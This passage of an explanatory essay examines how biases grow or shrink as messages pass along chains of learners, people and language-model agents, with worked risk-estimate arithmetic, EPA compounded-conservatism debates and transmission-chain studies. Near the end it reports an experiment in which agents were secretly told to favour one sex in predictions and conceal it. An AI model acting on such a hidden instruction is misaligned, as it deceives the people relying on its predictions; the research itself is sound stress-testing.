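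| Agent | Chain starting from "risky" | Chain starting from "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 52% | 16% |
| 4 | 41% | 20% |
| 5 | 35% | 22% |

If the agents behave as the theory assumes, 25 per cent is the prior probability they all give to "risky". The chain converges to that figure wherever it starts, without amplifying the agents' bias.

A chain can exaggerate a bias if each learner chooses the most probable answer instead of picking each answer in proportion to its probability. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome then depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that language models learning from examples in their prompts behave roughly this way, and that a long enough chain will settle on a single answer favoured by the prior.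 A lean of 55 to 45 would stay the same in a chain of learners that pick in proportion to probability, but could become a certainty if they always take the likelier answer.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the random version to GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. In one task they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the model answered again. By their estimate, the answers stopped changing systematically after two steps for lifespans, eight for the reigns of pharaohs and eleven for film earnings. The final answers looked broadly similar to human results where these were available.

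In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. Its estimate then set the probability of heads for the next ten flips. The chains started at 30, 50 or 70 per cent heads but tended to drift towards 0 or 100. Zhu and Griffiths list this task as converging after a single step, which seems inconsistent with the gradual drift they describe. If they used the same statistical test they report for another task, it could easily have missed this drift, because it mainly detects a general rise or fall and these estimates moved in both directions.

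The convergence proof of Griffiths and Kalish needs several conditions:

- All learners have the same prior, and learn and produce data in the same way.
- Each learner sees only what the previous one produced.
- Learners update by Bayes' rule and know how the data came about.
- They pick an answer at random according to its updated probability.
- No answer, once reached, traps the chain for good.
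- The chain is long enough for the starting point to stop mattering.

The packaging chain fails at least two of these conditions. Its agents have different instructions, which amounts to different priors, and it has only two hand-offs. It is also unclear how far language models meet the conditions about learning. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Instruction-trained models followed the prompt better but still leaned towards heads. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) used Zhu and Griffiths's coin-flip task to distinguish models that pick answers at random from models that decide deterministically. A chain of deterministic models need not reveal the prior. Perez and colleagues avoid the issue by fitting their line to the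 texts alone, without assuming that a model has a prior.

Ren and colleagues came closest to testing a prompt bias. Their agents saw examples of which objects were present when a light was on or off, inferred a rule, and used it to generate examples for the next agent. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, "Turn off the screen after the experiment." With each generation, the agents grew more likely to put "off" beside the screen in their rule, meaning that the screen did not switch on the light. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt with different strengths of bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence, this answer became almost certain in five of the six, but stronger evidence limited its rise.

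Checking the rules against the original examples didn't remove the bias. With one version of GPT-3.5, checking at every generation raised the number of examples the final rule explained from 4.8 to 7.7 out of eight, but the share of final rules with the screen marked "off" also rose, from 70 to 80 per cent. Ren and colleagues had chosen examples that fitted the rule whether the screen was "off" or not, so the biased answer could pass the check.

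Ren and colleagues' theory requires every generation to have the same prompt, so the added sentence is a repeated bias. Its effect could have accumulated even if each agent passed on less than it received, as the arithmetic above shows. They don't report a chain in which only the first agent had the sentence, so we can't tell from their result whether s was above 1.

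## How could a slight overweighting of risk change a decision?

A shift matters to the company only if it changes what the company does. The example below follows one added sentence through a chain of four agents to a decision. All its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### One added sentence

The packaging company now uses a researcher, an analyst, a reviewer and a decision agent to assess a proposal to switch supplier. The true chance that the switch will cause a serious loss is 10 per cent. That is also the usual rate for such proposals, so every agent starts from it. The decision agent has instructions to reject any proposal whose estimated chance of serious loss is above 20 per cent.

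The researcher's prompt asks for the ten most useful facts. In the neutral run, five of them count against the supplier and five count in its favour. The developer then adds one sentence to the prompt: "Pay particular attention to risks." The researcher leaves out the fact that the factory passed its last audit, and includes the fact that a single machine prints all the boxes. Its notes now read:

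"Three of 40 trial deliveries were late. The only warehouse is on a flood plain. Cash reserves are low. There are no spare lorries. The contract sets no penalty for lateness. A single machine prints all the boxes. Prices are 8 per cent lower. Two existing customers are satisfied. The factory has spare capacity. The supplier has flood insurance."

All ten facts are true, but six are now adverse and four favourable. If each adverse fact adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a serious loss and each favourable fact subtracts 0.2, five of each would cancel out. Six adverse and four favourable facts would add a net 0.4.

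The analyst reads the notes and writes: "Six findings count against the supplier and four in its favour. The chance of a serious loss is 14.2 per cent, which is higher than usual."

The reviewer reads both the notes and the assessment. It writes: "The findings lean towards risk, and the analyst also considers this supplier riskier than usual. The chance of a serious loss is 19.8 per cent." It has added 0.4 for the facts and another 0.4 for the analyst's verdict, although the verdict is based entirely on those facts.

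The decision agent reads everything and adds 0.4 three times, once for each source that points to a higher risk. It writes, "The findings, the analyst and the reviewer all point to a higher risk. The chance of a serious loss is 26.9 per cent. Rejected."

A reader can check these figures by starting with odds of 1 to 9, or 0.1111. Adding x to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^x, and the probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

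| Agent | Shift in log-odds | New odds | Estimate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.4 | 0.1111 × 1.492 = 0.1658 | 0.1658 ÷ 1.1658 = 14.2% | 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 |
| Reviewer | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.1111 × 2.226 = 0.2473 | 0.2473 ÷ 1.2473 = 19.8% | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 |
| Decision agent | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.1111 × 3.320 = 0.3689 | 0.3689 ÷ 1.3689 = 26.9% | 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 |

The notes already carry a shift of 0.4, which the analyst passes on unchanged, so its gain is 1. Over the whole chain the shift triples to 1.2. In percentage points, the shifts for the analyst, reviewer and decision agent are 4.2, 9.8 and 16.9, which would make the reviewer's gain 2.3 and the decision agent's 1.7. Gains depend on the scale used, so a reported gain means little unless the scale is clear.

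Moving an estimate from 10 per cent to 20 takes a shift of 0.81. Counting the evidence twice gives 0.8, just short of that, and counting it three times gives 1.2. The decision agent treated the reviewer's report as one more piece of evidence worth 0.4. If it had instead added the reviewer's whole shift of 0.8, the total would have been 1.6 and the estimate 35.5 per cent.

Neither the sentence nor the double counting alone would have caused the proposal to be rejected. The final estimate would be 14.2 per cent with only the sentence. It would be 10 per cent with only the double counting, because there would be no bias to triple.

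The analyst's arithmetic was correct, but it treated the notes as a fair selection of the facts. If it had seen the added sentence, it could have reasoned that a researcher looking for risks would report six adverse facts even about an ordinary supplier, and left its estimate at 10 per cent.

### A hundred proposals

Now suppose the company considers 100 proposals, with true risks spread evenly from 0 to 40 per cent. Each assessment starts from the proposal's true risk, the neutral notes are balanced, and the added sentence always produces the same first shift of 0.4.

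The 20 per cent limit corresponds to odds of 0.25. If the chain multiplies the odds by 1.492, it rejects every proposal whose true odds are above 0.25 ÷ 1.492 = 0.168, a risk of 14.4 per cent. If it multiplies them by 3.320, it rejects every proposal whose true risk is above 7.0 per cent.

| Chain | Rejects true risks above | Proposals rejected | Serious losses expected among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
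| Neutral | 20% | 50 | 5.0 |
| Carries the first shift unchanged | 14.4% | 64 | 2.6 |
| Counts the evidence three times | 7.0% | 82.5 | 0.6 |

The double-counting chain turns down 32.5 of the 50 proposals that the company would accept under its own rule. It also avoids more than four serious losses, so whether the company is worse off depends on how much each serious loss costs.

The errors that change the company's decisions are smaller than some that don't. A proposal with a true risk of 30 per cent is estimated at 58.7 per cent, an error of nearly 29 points, but the company would have rejected it anyway. The estimate for the original proposal is off by only 17 points, yet that reverses the decision. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) distinguishes errors that move an estimate across a decision boundary from larger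 ones that leave it on the same side, and concludes that the average error in a set of probabilities does not determine how much is lost by acting on them.

Real notes would often be lopsided even without the added sentence, and double counting would then exaggerate the good news about some suppliers and the bad news about others.

### Three variants

In the first variant, the later agents are sceptical. The analyst still reaches 14.2 per cent, but the reviewer passes on only half of the shift and the decision agent half of what remains. The shift falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then 0.1, and the estimate falls to 11.9 per cent and then 10.9 per cent. The company accepts the proposal, and the added sentence has little remaining effect.

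In the second, the analyst goes back to the full source material instead of relying on the ten facts. It finds the audit result that the researcher left out, sees that the evidence is balanced, and returns the estimate to 10 per cent, so the later agents have no shift to count twice.

The third case removes the sentence from the researcher's prompt and tells each of the other three agents to multiply the estimate it receives by 1.25 "for safety". The analyst raises 10 per cent to 12.5, the reviewer raises that to 15.6, and the decision agent raises it to 19.5. This is repeated bias, and if only the analyst's prompt had the instruction, the estimate would stay at 12.5 per cent.

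In the third variant, the proposal passes by half a percentage point. A fourth agent with the same instruction would raise the risk estimate to 24.4 per cent, and the proposal would be rejected. Across the 100 proposals, three successive increases of a quarter raise the number of rejections from 50 to 74.

### Compounded conservatism

Environmental risk assessors have argued about the third variant for decades. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls it "compounded conservatism" or "creeping safety" when an assessor puts a cautious, high value on each of several inputs and combines them into one estimate of risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, give the simplest case. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

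Nichols and Zeckhauser criticized how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks. The agency first estimated how much of a substance entered the environment, then how much of it reached people, and finally how likely a given dose was to cause cancer. At the first stage, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. At the second, it estimated the maximum individual risk for somebody who spent an entire life at the most polluted spot. At the third, it used data from the most sensitive strain of animal. They thought that each choice could look prudent on its own, but that the choices together could make the final figure implausible.

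High percentiles compound in a similar way. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent, equally variable quantities, each with a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve). An assessor multiplies their 95th percentiles, each of which is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The three margins add up to 4.93 standard deviations, but the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √3, or 1.73, times that of one quantity. The estimated risk is therefore 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile.

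EPA staff replied to such criticism in *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004). They accepted the reasoning for inputs whose distributions have the same shape and variability, but said that real inputs rarely match. If the concentration of a chemical varies a thousandfold and the other inputs vary by a quarter, the result depends almost entirely on which concentration the assessor chooses. Combining an average concentration with high values for the other inputs can then give a result close to average. In the lognormal example, suppose one quantity varies ten times as much as the other two. Taking its median and the 95th percentile of the other two gives only about the 63rd percentile overall.

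Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, examined simple products and five published simulations, and found dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others. Margins can therefore multiply to an absurd degree, but they do not always do so.

A more basic objection is that a high percentile may not be cautious. The EPA staff imagined 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but the mean is 19.47 (the staff paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 1.947). *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix that one member of a divided committee wrote for a 1994 National Academies report, notes that the 95th percentile of a very uncertain quantity can fall below the mean, and that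 each extra "cautious" step then makes the result less cautious.

This objection doesn't justify the three agents' overweighting of risk. They start from a 10 per cent chance that already allows for everything known about the supplier, not from a skewed range of concentrations, so multiplying that chance by 1.25 can only make it less accurate.

An EPA assessor can lay out the whole formula and count the margins, but the decision agent receives only "15.6 per cent" and can't tell that it already includes two margins. The Nuclear Institute's guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* warns that combining cautious inputs can give a wildly unrealistic result without the analyst knowing. Under its guidance, the analysis should be conservative overall, but not every element has to be.

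### When is the extra caution right?

The company may have good reason to fear a serious loss more than a missed opportunity. Let L be what it loses by accepting a proposal that goes wrong, and B what it loses by rejecting one that would have gone well. If the chance of a serious loss is p, accepting has an expected cost of p × L and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Rejecting is cheaper when p × L is the larger of the two, which happens when

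p > B / (B + L)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to test whether models act on their own stated probabilities. A limit of 20 per cent suits a company if a serious loss would cost it four times as much as a missed opportunity, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the loss would cost nine times as much, the limit would be 10 per cent, and at nineteen times it would be 5 per cent. So the company is right to reject the supplier if a serious loss would cost more than nine times as much, even though the true risk is only 10 per cent.

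If the ratio really is four to one, the 50 proposals that the neutral chain accepts are worth 25 units of B (45 successes minus five serious losses at 4 each). The added sentence reduces that value by about 2 units in the chain that carries the first shift and by 10.6 in the double-counting chain. A shift three times as large loses about five times as much value because it makes the chain reject more of the proposals that were clearly worth accepting.

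Caution also reduced rewards in an experiment with a foraging game. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.3 70B adopt personas with different attitudes to risk. The agents chose among nine locations, where going further brought more food and a greater chance of attack by a predator. When playing alone, agents with the risk-averse persona were attacked in 14.5 per cent of trials, compared with 26.6 per cent for the neutral persona, but their average reward was 7.70 instead of 12.09. Whether fewer attacks justify the lower reward depends on how bad an attack is.

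The sentence might also belong in the researcher's prompt because the researcher tends to overlook risks without it. The company could check this against past proposals. If about 10 per cent of the proposals that the neutral notes gave a 10 per cent chance of going badly did so, the neutral estimates were sound, and the sentence expresses a preference about outcomes.

### Why the preference belongs in the threshold

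For a single yes-or-no decision, inflating the risk estimate can have exactly the same effect as lowering the threshold for rejection. Adding 1.2 to the log-odds and rejecting above 20 per cent gives the same answers as leaving the estimate alone and rejecting above 7.0 per cent. The manager who set the limit at 20 per cent chose to treat a serious loss as four times as bad as a missed opportunity. A 7.0 per cent limit treats it as 13.3 times as bad, so the chain has more than tripled the manager's ratio without anyone deciding to change it.

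A company that knew the size of the shift could compensate by raising its limit to 45 per cent. That would work only until somebody edited a prompt or added an agent, whereas a threshold stated once means the same thing however many agents come before it.

Inflated estimates also distort comparisons between options. Suppose one supplier has a true risk of 15 per cent, and one agent in the chain assessing it raises the estimate by a quarter, to 18.8 per cent. A second supplier has a true risk of 10 per cent, but three agents in its chain each raise the estimate by a quarter, bringing it to 19.5 per cent. The company picks the first supplier, although its true risk is 50 per cent higher. Changing the threshold for acceptable risk would not correct the ranking.

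Nichols and Zeckhauser describe the same mistake in a choice between two chemicals. The first carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. The second is probably harmless, but has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Anyone who compares the worst cases will choose the first, although the expected risk from the second is only 1 in 20,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that people buy fire insurance without persuading themselves that their house will burn down. They recommend that assessors report expected values and that policy makers decide how much weight to give to safety.

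A regulator can also end up applying its caution twice. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* describes the limits the EPA set for cleaning up contaminated land, one of which was that no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the people exposed should face a risk above the goal. The EPA's guidance on estimating the risk then added further cautious assumptions. According to the article, the clean-ups would give far more protection than the agency had decided to require.

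The National Academies appendix defends building caution into the estimates themselves. Its example is a traveller going to the airport who isn't sure whether there will be a long queue. She would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late so, on this argument, she doesn't want a best guess of the journey time. Her preference is a good reason to leave early, but she can do that without overestimating how long the journey takes. A best guess is also more useful if she wants to tell a friend when to expect her.

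The appendix's better argument is that factors nobody has thought of are more likely to add to a risk than to reduce it. If that is true, an expected value should include them, and a higher estimate would be more accurate. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that in some areas there is too little evidence to say objectively how likely each estimate is, and that all one can do is ask several experts for their own probabilities. An analyst agent has the same difficulty when a supplier refuses to show its accounts. The analyst must assume something, and a cautious assumption does less harm if the decision agent can see that it is cautious.

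Moving the preference into the threshold helps only if the decision agent follows that threshold. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this with invented patients who might need emergency care. They asked models separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation, then calculated the cost ratio that would explain both answers. When the prompt gave no ratio, the implied ratio varied considerably between models and reasoning settings. When the prompt stated a ratio, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed it closely over most of the range. Claude models moved towards the stated ratio but fell short of it, and some models without reasoning barely moved. Stating the probability threshold directly worked about as well as stating the costs.

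In tests by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, smaller models (up to 12 billion parameters) also changed their stated probabilities when the prompt mentioned what was at stake, although the evidence was the same. A company that tells every agent in its chain how much a serious loss would cost may therefore get inflated probability estimates as well as a cautious threshold.

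## Does risk in particular grow as messages are passed on?

In the packaging example, the later agents tripled the shift that one added sentence caused. That example was invented, but researchers have tested whether real messages about danger become more alarming as they move along a chain, most directly in experiments with people.

### Conversations about triclosan

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how people pass on information about triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of triclosan's benefits and harms. That person then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. There were 15 chains of 7 to 12 people, and the researchers analysed up to ten people in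 each.

They tracked 61 pieces of information, most of which soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53 per cent of what came up in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87 per cent.

Coders also marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Both positive and negative sentences became rarer, but positive ones declined faster. On the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth position had 24 per cent as many negative sentences as the first and 11 per cent as many positive ones, so the ratio of negative to positive sentences more than doubled.

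Participants rated the danger before and after the experiment. Those who ended up more worried tended to pass on more of the negative material and less of the positive, but the correlation was weak (0.25). People moved an estimated 45 per cent of the way from their initial view towards the message they received.

That estimate may be unreliable for two reasons. Almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so participants first rated chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, and some of the apparent change may come from the change of question. The first rating also appears on both sides of the comparison. Someone who happens to give too high a first rating will seem to have received a reassuring message and to have become less worried, even if the message had no effect.

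### Why small biases became extreme in the simulations

The real chains varied a great deal, so Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated the process. Each simulated person starts with a level of concern between 0 and 1. The message is a number of positive and negative statements, and its signal is the negative share. When the message arrives, the person's concern changes:

new concern = initial concern + influence × (signal − initial concern)

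If influence is 0.45, a balanced message lowers a person's concern from 0.65 to 0.58. Before passing the message on, the person adds a negative statement with a probability equal to their new concern, and otherwise removes one. They do the reverse with positive statements. A message that started with ten statements of each kind would then have, on average, 10.17 negative and 9.83 positive ones. The printed formula appears to swap the two kinds of statement, which would make worried people spread reassurance and contradict the results.

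When the simulated people had the same spread of initial concern as the real ones, the results after ten positions resembled the experiment's. After 50 positions, the message was usually either strongly negative or strongly positive. Even a neutral message passed among neutral people could go to one extreme, because a few early chance changes influenced everyone who came later.

Under this rule, a person with a concern of 0.6 is more likely to add a negative statement than to remove one, however negative the message already is. A message passed along a chain of such people therefore keeps drifting towards 100 per cent negative. If each person instead moved the message towards their own level of concern, it would settle at 60 per cent. The simulation shows how a small bias could become extreme, but chains of ten people are too short to show which rule people follow.

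### How much did each person add?

A second experiment can separate what people passed on from what they added. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains with eight positions each, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. People wrote messages instead of talking. The first person in each chain read four documents containing equal numbers of positive and negative statements. At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches, and in one branch the sixth person read the original documents as well as the latest message.

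The negative share of the messages rose along the nuclear chains but did not rise significantly along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills had expected a difference, because people tend to see nuclear accidents as uncontrollable and catastrophic. However, when they directly compared how the share changed along the chains for the two topics, they found no significant difference. The negative share was higher overall in the nuclear chains, at 74 per cent compared with 65 per cent in the food additive chains.

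Rereading the documents reduced distortion but did not stop messages in the nuclear chains from becoming more negative. In the branch that reread the documents, 20 per cent of statements were distorted, compared with 61 per cent in the other branch. In the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was still more negative than the first person's, although both had read the same documents. The two branches did not differ significantly in negativity, but with only seven nuclear chains the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from rereading.

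Jagiello and Hills also estimated how the negative share of a message depended on that of the message before it, allowing for the writer's prior knowledge and initial view of the risk. If one incoming message was 10 percentage points more negative than another, the outgoing message was typically only about 5.7 points more negative. This corresponds to a passed-on share of about 0.57 in the two-number model used earlier. People therefore reduced the differences between messages, but they also added negativity of their own, more if they were worried to begin with and less if they knew the subject well.

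This looks like a repeated bias, because everyone in the chain is already somewhat worried. If language-model agents also passed on 0.57 of any shift they received, a one-off shift of 4 points in the researcher's notes would shrink to 2.3 points in the analyst's assessment and 1.3 on the manager's page. If each of the three prompts added 4 points, the shifts would instead be 4, 6.3 and 7.6 points.

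### People can also play a risk down

Both experiments draw on the social amplification of risk framework, which researchers from Clark University and the research group Decision Research introduced in 1988. They wanted to explain why the public worries a lot about some hazards that experts consider minor, and little about others that experts consider serious. In the framework, any person or organization that receives and passes on information about a risk is an "amplification station", whether a scientist, a newspaper, a public agency or a friend.

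An amplification station can weaken a message as well as strengthen it. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) give radon gas, car accidents and smoking as examples of serious hazards that people may underrate. They note that most research using the framework concerns amplification, even though researchers have long recognised that attenuation is equally common. Readers of that research could easily think that risk usually grows as messages are passed on.

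Some critics say the framework cannot be tested and is useful only for explaining events afterwards. Another objection is that it treats the experts' assessment as correct and everyone else's as a distortion.

*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) adapted the triclosan experiment to study a single link in the chain. About half of the 146 participants first had to speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience, while the rest did a less stressful task. Each participant then read articles about triclosan and wrote a message for someone else.

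After people read the articles, concern rose by 23 points on a 100-point scale in the control group but by only 11 in the stressed group. From the group averages, the researchers calculated an influence of 0.43 for the control group and 0.23 for the stressed group. The control group's figure supports the earlier estimate of 0.45, and this time both ratings were about triclosan. The effect of stress depended on how it was measured. People with a larger rise in the stress hormone cortisol became less concerned by the articles, while those who said they felt more stressed tended to be more concerned and to write more alarming messages.

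Whether the messages amplified the risk depends on how one counts.

| | Articles | Control group's messages | Stressed group's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative statements | 36% | 43% | 37% |
| Positive statements | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Neutral statements | 55% | 44% | 49% |
| Negative share, leaving out neutral statements | 80% | 77% | 73% |

The last row, calculated from the other figures, uses the measure that Moussaïd and colleagues used for their chains. By that measure, both groups' messages were slightly less alarming than the articles they had read. The first row shows an increase in both groups because people left out neutral material.

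In other settings, reassurance can spread faster or further than alarm. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (2020) let people in a network send each other "safe" or "danger" signals, and the safe signals spread faster, even when a disaster was coming. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022), false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round in which disaster struck, but warnings spread further in later rounds.

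### Threats in an early model's summaries

The first evidence from language models comes from Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They asked a version of ChatGPT released in January 2023 to summarise a text, then summarise its own summary, then summarise the result again. They ran five such chains in each of five experiments, using texts from earlier studies of people.

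One text, a consumer report on a running shoe, included a threat (the strap could cause sprained ankles during other activities), a harmless drawback (the fabric might smell) and neutral details of how the maker customises the shoe. The model retained threats at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than the other statements. It retained harmless drawbacks at a rate only 7 points higher than neutral details, so the preference was mostly for threats rather than bad news in general. In a story about a flight to Australia, the model also tended to resolve ambiguous events negatively, for instance by describing a man who took an old woman's bag as a thief.

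Most of the change came in the first summary, and the text stayed fairly stable after that. A preference for threats can therefore make a text more alarming without growing from step to step.

It also does not necessarily increase a prompt bias. Suppose the neutral notes contain 5 threats and 15 other statements, and a summariser keeps 80 per cent of the threats and 30 per cent of the rest. In the biased notes, a sixth threat replaces one of the other statements.

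| | Threats in the notes | Threats in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral run | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 8.5 (47.1%) |
| Biased run | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4.8 of 9 (53.3%) |
| Shift | 5 points | 6.3 points |

The summariser makes both versions far more alarming, but the shift between them grows only from 5 points to 6.3. On the log-odds scale the shift stays the same, because the summariser keeps a fixed proportion of each kind of statement, which multiplies the odds by the same factor in both versions. A company that looked only at the summary might blame the prompt for an emphasis on threats that came mostly from the summariser.

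Counting the details a model retains also leaves out the material it adds. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024) had 1,068 people rate the emotions in complete retellings, including new material, and found that the emotions stayed stable. It suggests that ChatGPT may keep negative details while adding content that offsets them.

### A hundred hand-offs with Gemini

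Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and much longer chains. Each agent received the previous agent's message and instructions to pass the important parts to the next. After 100 hand-offs, a final agent rewrote the message for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for each starting text, then asked people to read either an original or a final version.

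One text was a 195-word news article about renovating libraries, in which the researchers tracked 26 facts. On average, 8.8 facts remained in a final text of about 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 hand-offs. In the original article, a councilman warned that the timetable was unrealistic and the budget likely to increase, as it had for an earlier project that cost 40 per cent more than planned. His warnings were made up of claims, hedges, quotations and percentages, which were among the first kinds of information to disappear. Only 1 per cent of the people who read the final version could identify him. The chain probably made the library project look less risky.

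To study certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. The versions started with scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 hand-offs, all ten were close to 4.4, with a gap of 0.60 points between the highest and lowest. Such a chain might therefore make a tentative warning firmer and an emphatic one milder. People found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was tentative or confident.

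Emotions changed less predictably. The researchers wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. A language model then judged which emotion was strongest in each later version.

| Original emotion | Still strongest after 100 hand-offs | Still strongest after the rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
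| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety survived almost every chain, but a single rewrite afterwards usually removed it, most often turning it into hope. If a business chain behaved the same way, the agent that writes for the manager could remove worry that all the earlier agents had preserved. The result may not apply there, however, because encouraging someone who is nervous about a new job is different from telling a manager that a warehouse won't flood. When the final agent rewrote the library article for a human, the number of surviving facts hardly changed.

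The closest result to a growing emphasis on risk comes from a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The text gave four arguments, based on free speech, educational value, physical safety and the university's reputation. People who read the final version rated safety as more important than those who read the original did (4.43 versus 4.00 on a 5-point scale), but the two groups rated free speech and educational value about the same. Their support for hosting the speaker did not differ significantly.

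The agents did not necessarily favour the safety argument. By the researchers' count of key terms, 29 per cent of it survived, compared with 27 per cent of the free speech argument. Across this text and another about housing, arguments for and against a proposal survived about equally well, at 19 and 20 per cent. Arguments that people find more persuasive survived better, and the safety argument was one of them.

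A third text gave three views of data collection, one on its benefits, one on its risks and one on its effect on public trust. On average, fewer than one of the three survived. That average does not show whether the view about risks lasted longer than the view about benefits.

### Would later agents add a push of their own?

Ghafouri and Ferrara gave every agent the same neutral instruction, so most of their results describe the baseline that a prompt bias would shift. The sweetener texts come closest to testing a one-off bias, because they differed only at the start. Those differences almost vanished over 100 hand-offs, although a chain of three or four agents might preserve much more of them. Jagiello and Hills also found that people reduced the differences between the messages they received. In both experiments, the later links influenced the result more than the starting text did.

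Whether risk grows in a chain of agents therefore depends heavily on what the later agents add. Wording can influence an agent, as Okada and colleagues showed with a risk-averse persona and Yamin and colleagues showed with prompts that mentioned the stakes. But both studies tested individual agents, so they don't show how an agent with a clean prompt responds to another agent's slightly cautious report.

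The effect of training is also uncertain. Perez and colleagues found that rude language soon disappeared from nearly all their chains, and Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training models to be helpful makes them turn anxiety into hope. But neither experiment isolated the effect of training. A calmer tone also doesn't necessarily mean less emphasis on risk. "The warehouse is on a flood plain, so we recommend rejecting the supplier" is calm and polite, but it damages the supplier as much as an alarmed version would.

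None of these experiments compared the same chain of language models with and without an instruction to watch for risks, so the growth in the packaging example is a prediction. It also relies on double counting, which these chains were poorly suited to reveal because their agents and participants normally received only the latest message. The decision agent in the example reads everything written before it.

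## What have experiments on biased agents found?

Several research groups have deliberately biased one or more agents and measured the final output. The biases concerned students' sex, a political vote or policy, and none was an instruction to watch for risks. Some groups report that agents amplify a bias and others that they weaken it, but much of this disagreement comes from differences in how they set up their experiments and measured the results.

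### A biased instruction in one agent's prompt

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing a sentence like the one in the researcher's prompt. Their experiment on predicting students' results used public records of 395 secondary school students taking maths and 649 taking Portuguese. A fifth of each set served as the test, which makes 79 maths students and 130 Portuguese students. They compared three pipelines:

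- In the one-agent pipeline, a prediction agent judges the students from their records.
- In the two-agent pipeline, an explanation agent reads statistics about the whole dataset and summarises what predicts failure. The prediction agent then reads the summary along with the records.
- In the three-agent pipeline, an ordinary statistical model also makes a prediction for each student. If it agrees with the prediction agent, the pipeline uses the statistical model's figure. If they disagree, a judge agent decides.

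The added instruction was for an agent to give girls "strongly more favorable consideration" in borderline cases, lean towards predicting a pass, and not mention doing so. Another version favoured boys. These instructions are much blunter than "Pay particular attention to risks."

Written as a formula, their measure of the effect, Favor Bias Strength, is:

strength = (neutral rate − biased rate, for the favoured sex) + (biased rate − neutral rate, for the other sex)

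Each rate is the share of students the pipeline predicts will fail. Suppose the instruction favours girls, and their predicted failure rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent while the boys' rises from 35 to 37. The strength is then 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. If about half of the 79 maths students are girls, changing the prediction for one girl changes the strength by about 0.025, so small differences mean little.

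The table gives the results for the two-agent pipeline with the maths data and the instruction to favour girls. All agents in a run used the same model.

| Model | Only the explanation agent biased | Only the prediction agent biased | Both biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.031 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.228 | 0.476 | 0.497 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.161 |
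| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.145 | 0.183 | 0.226 |

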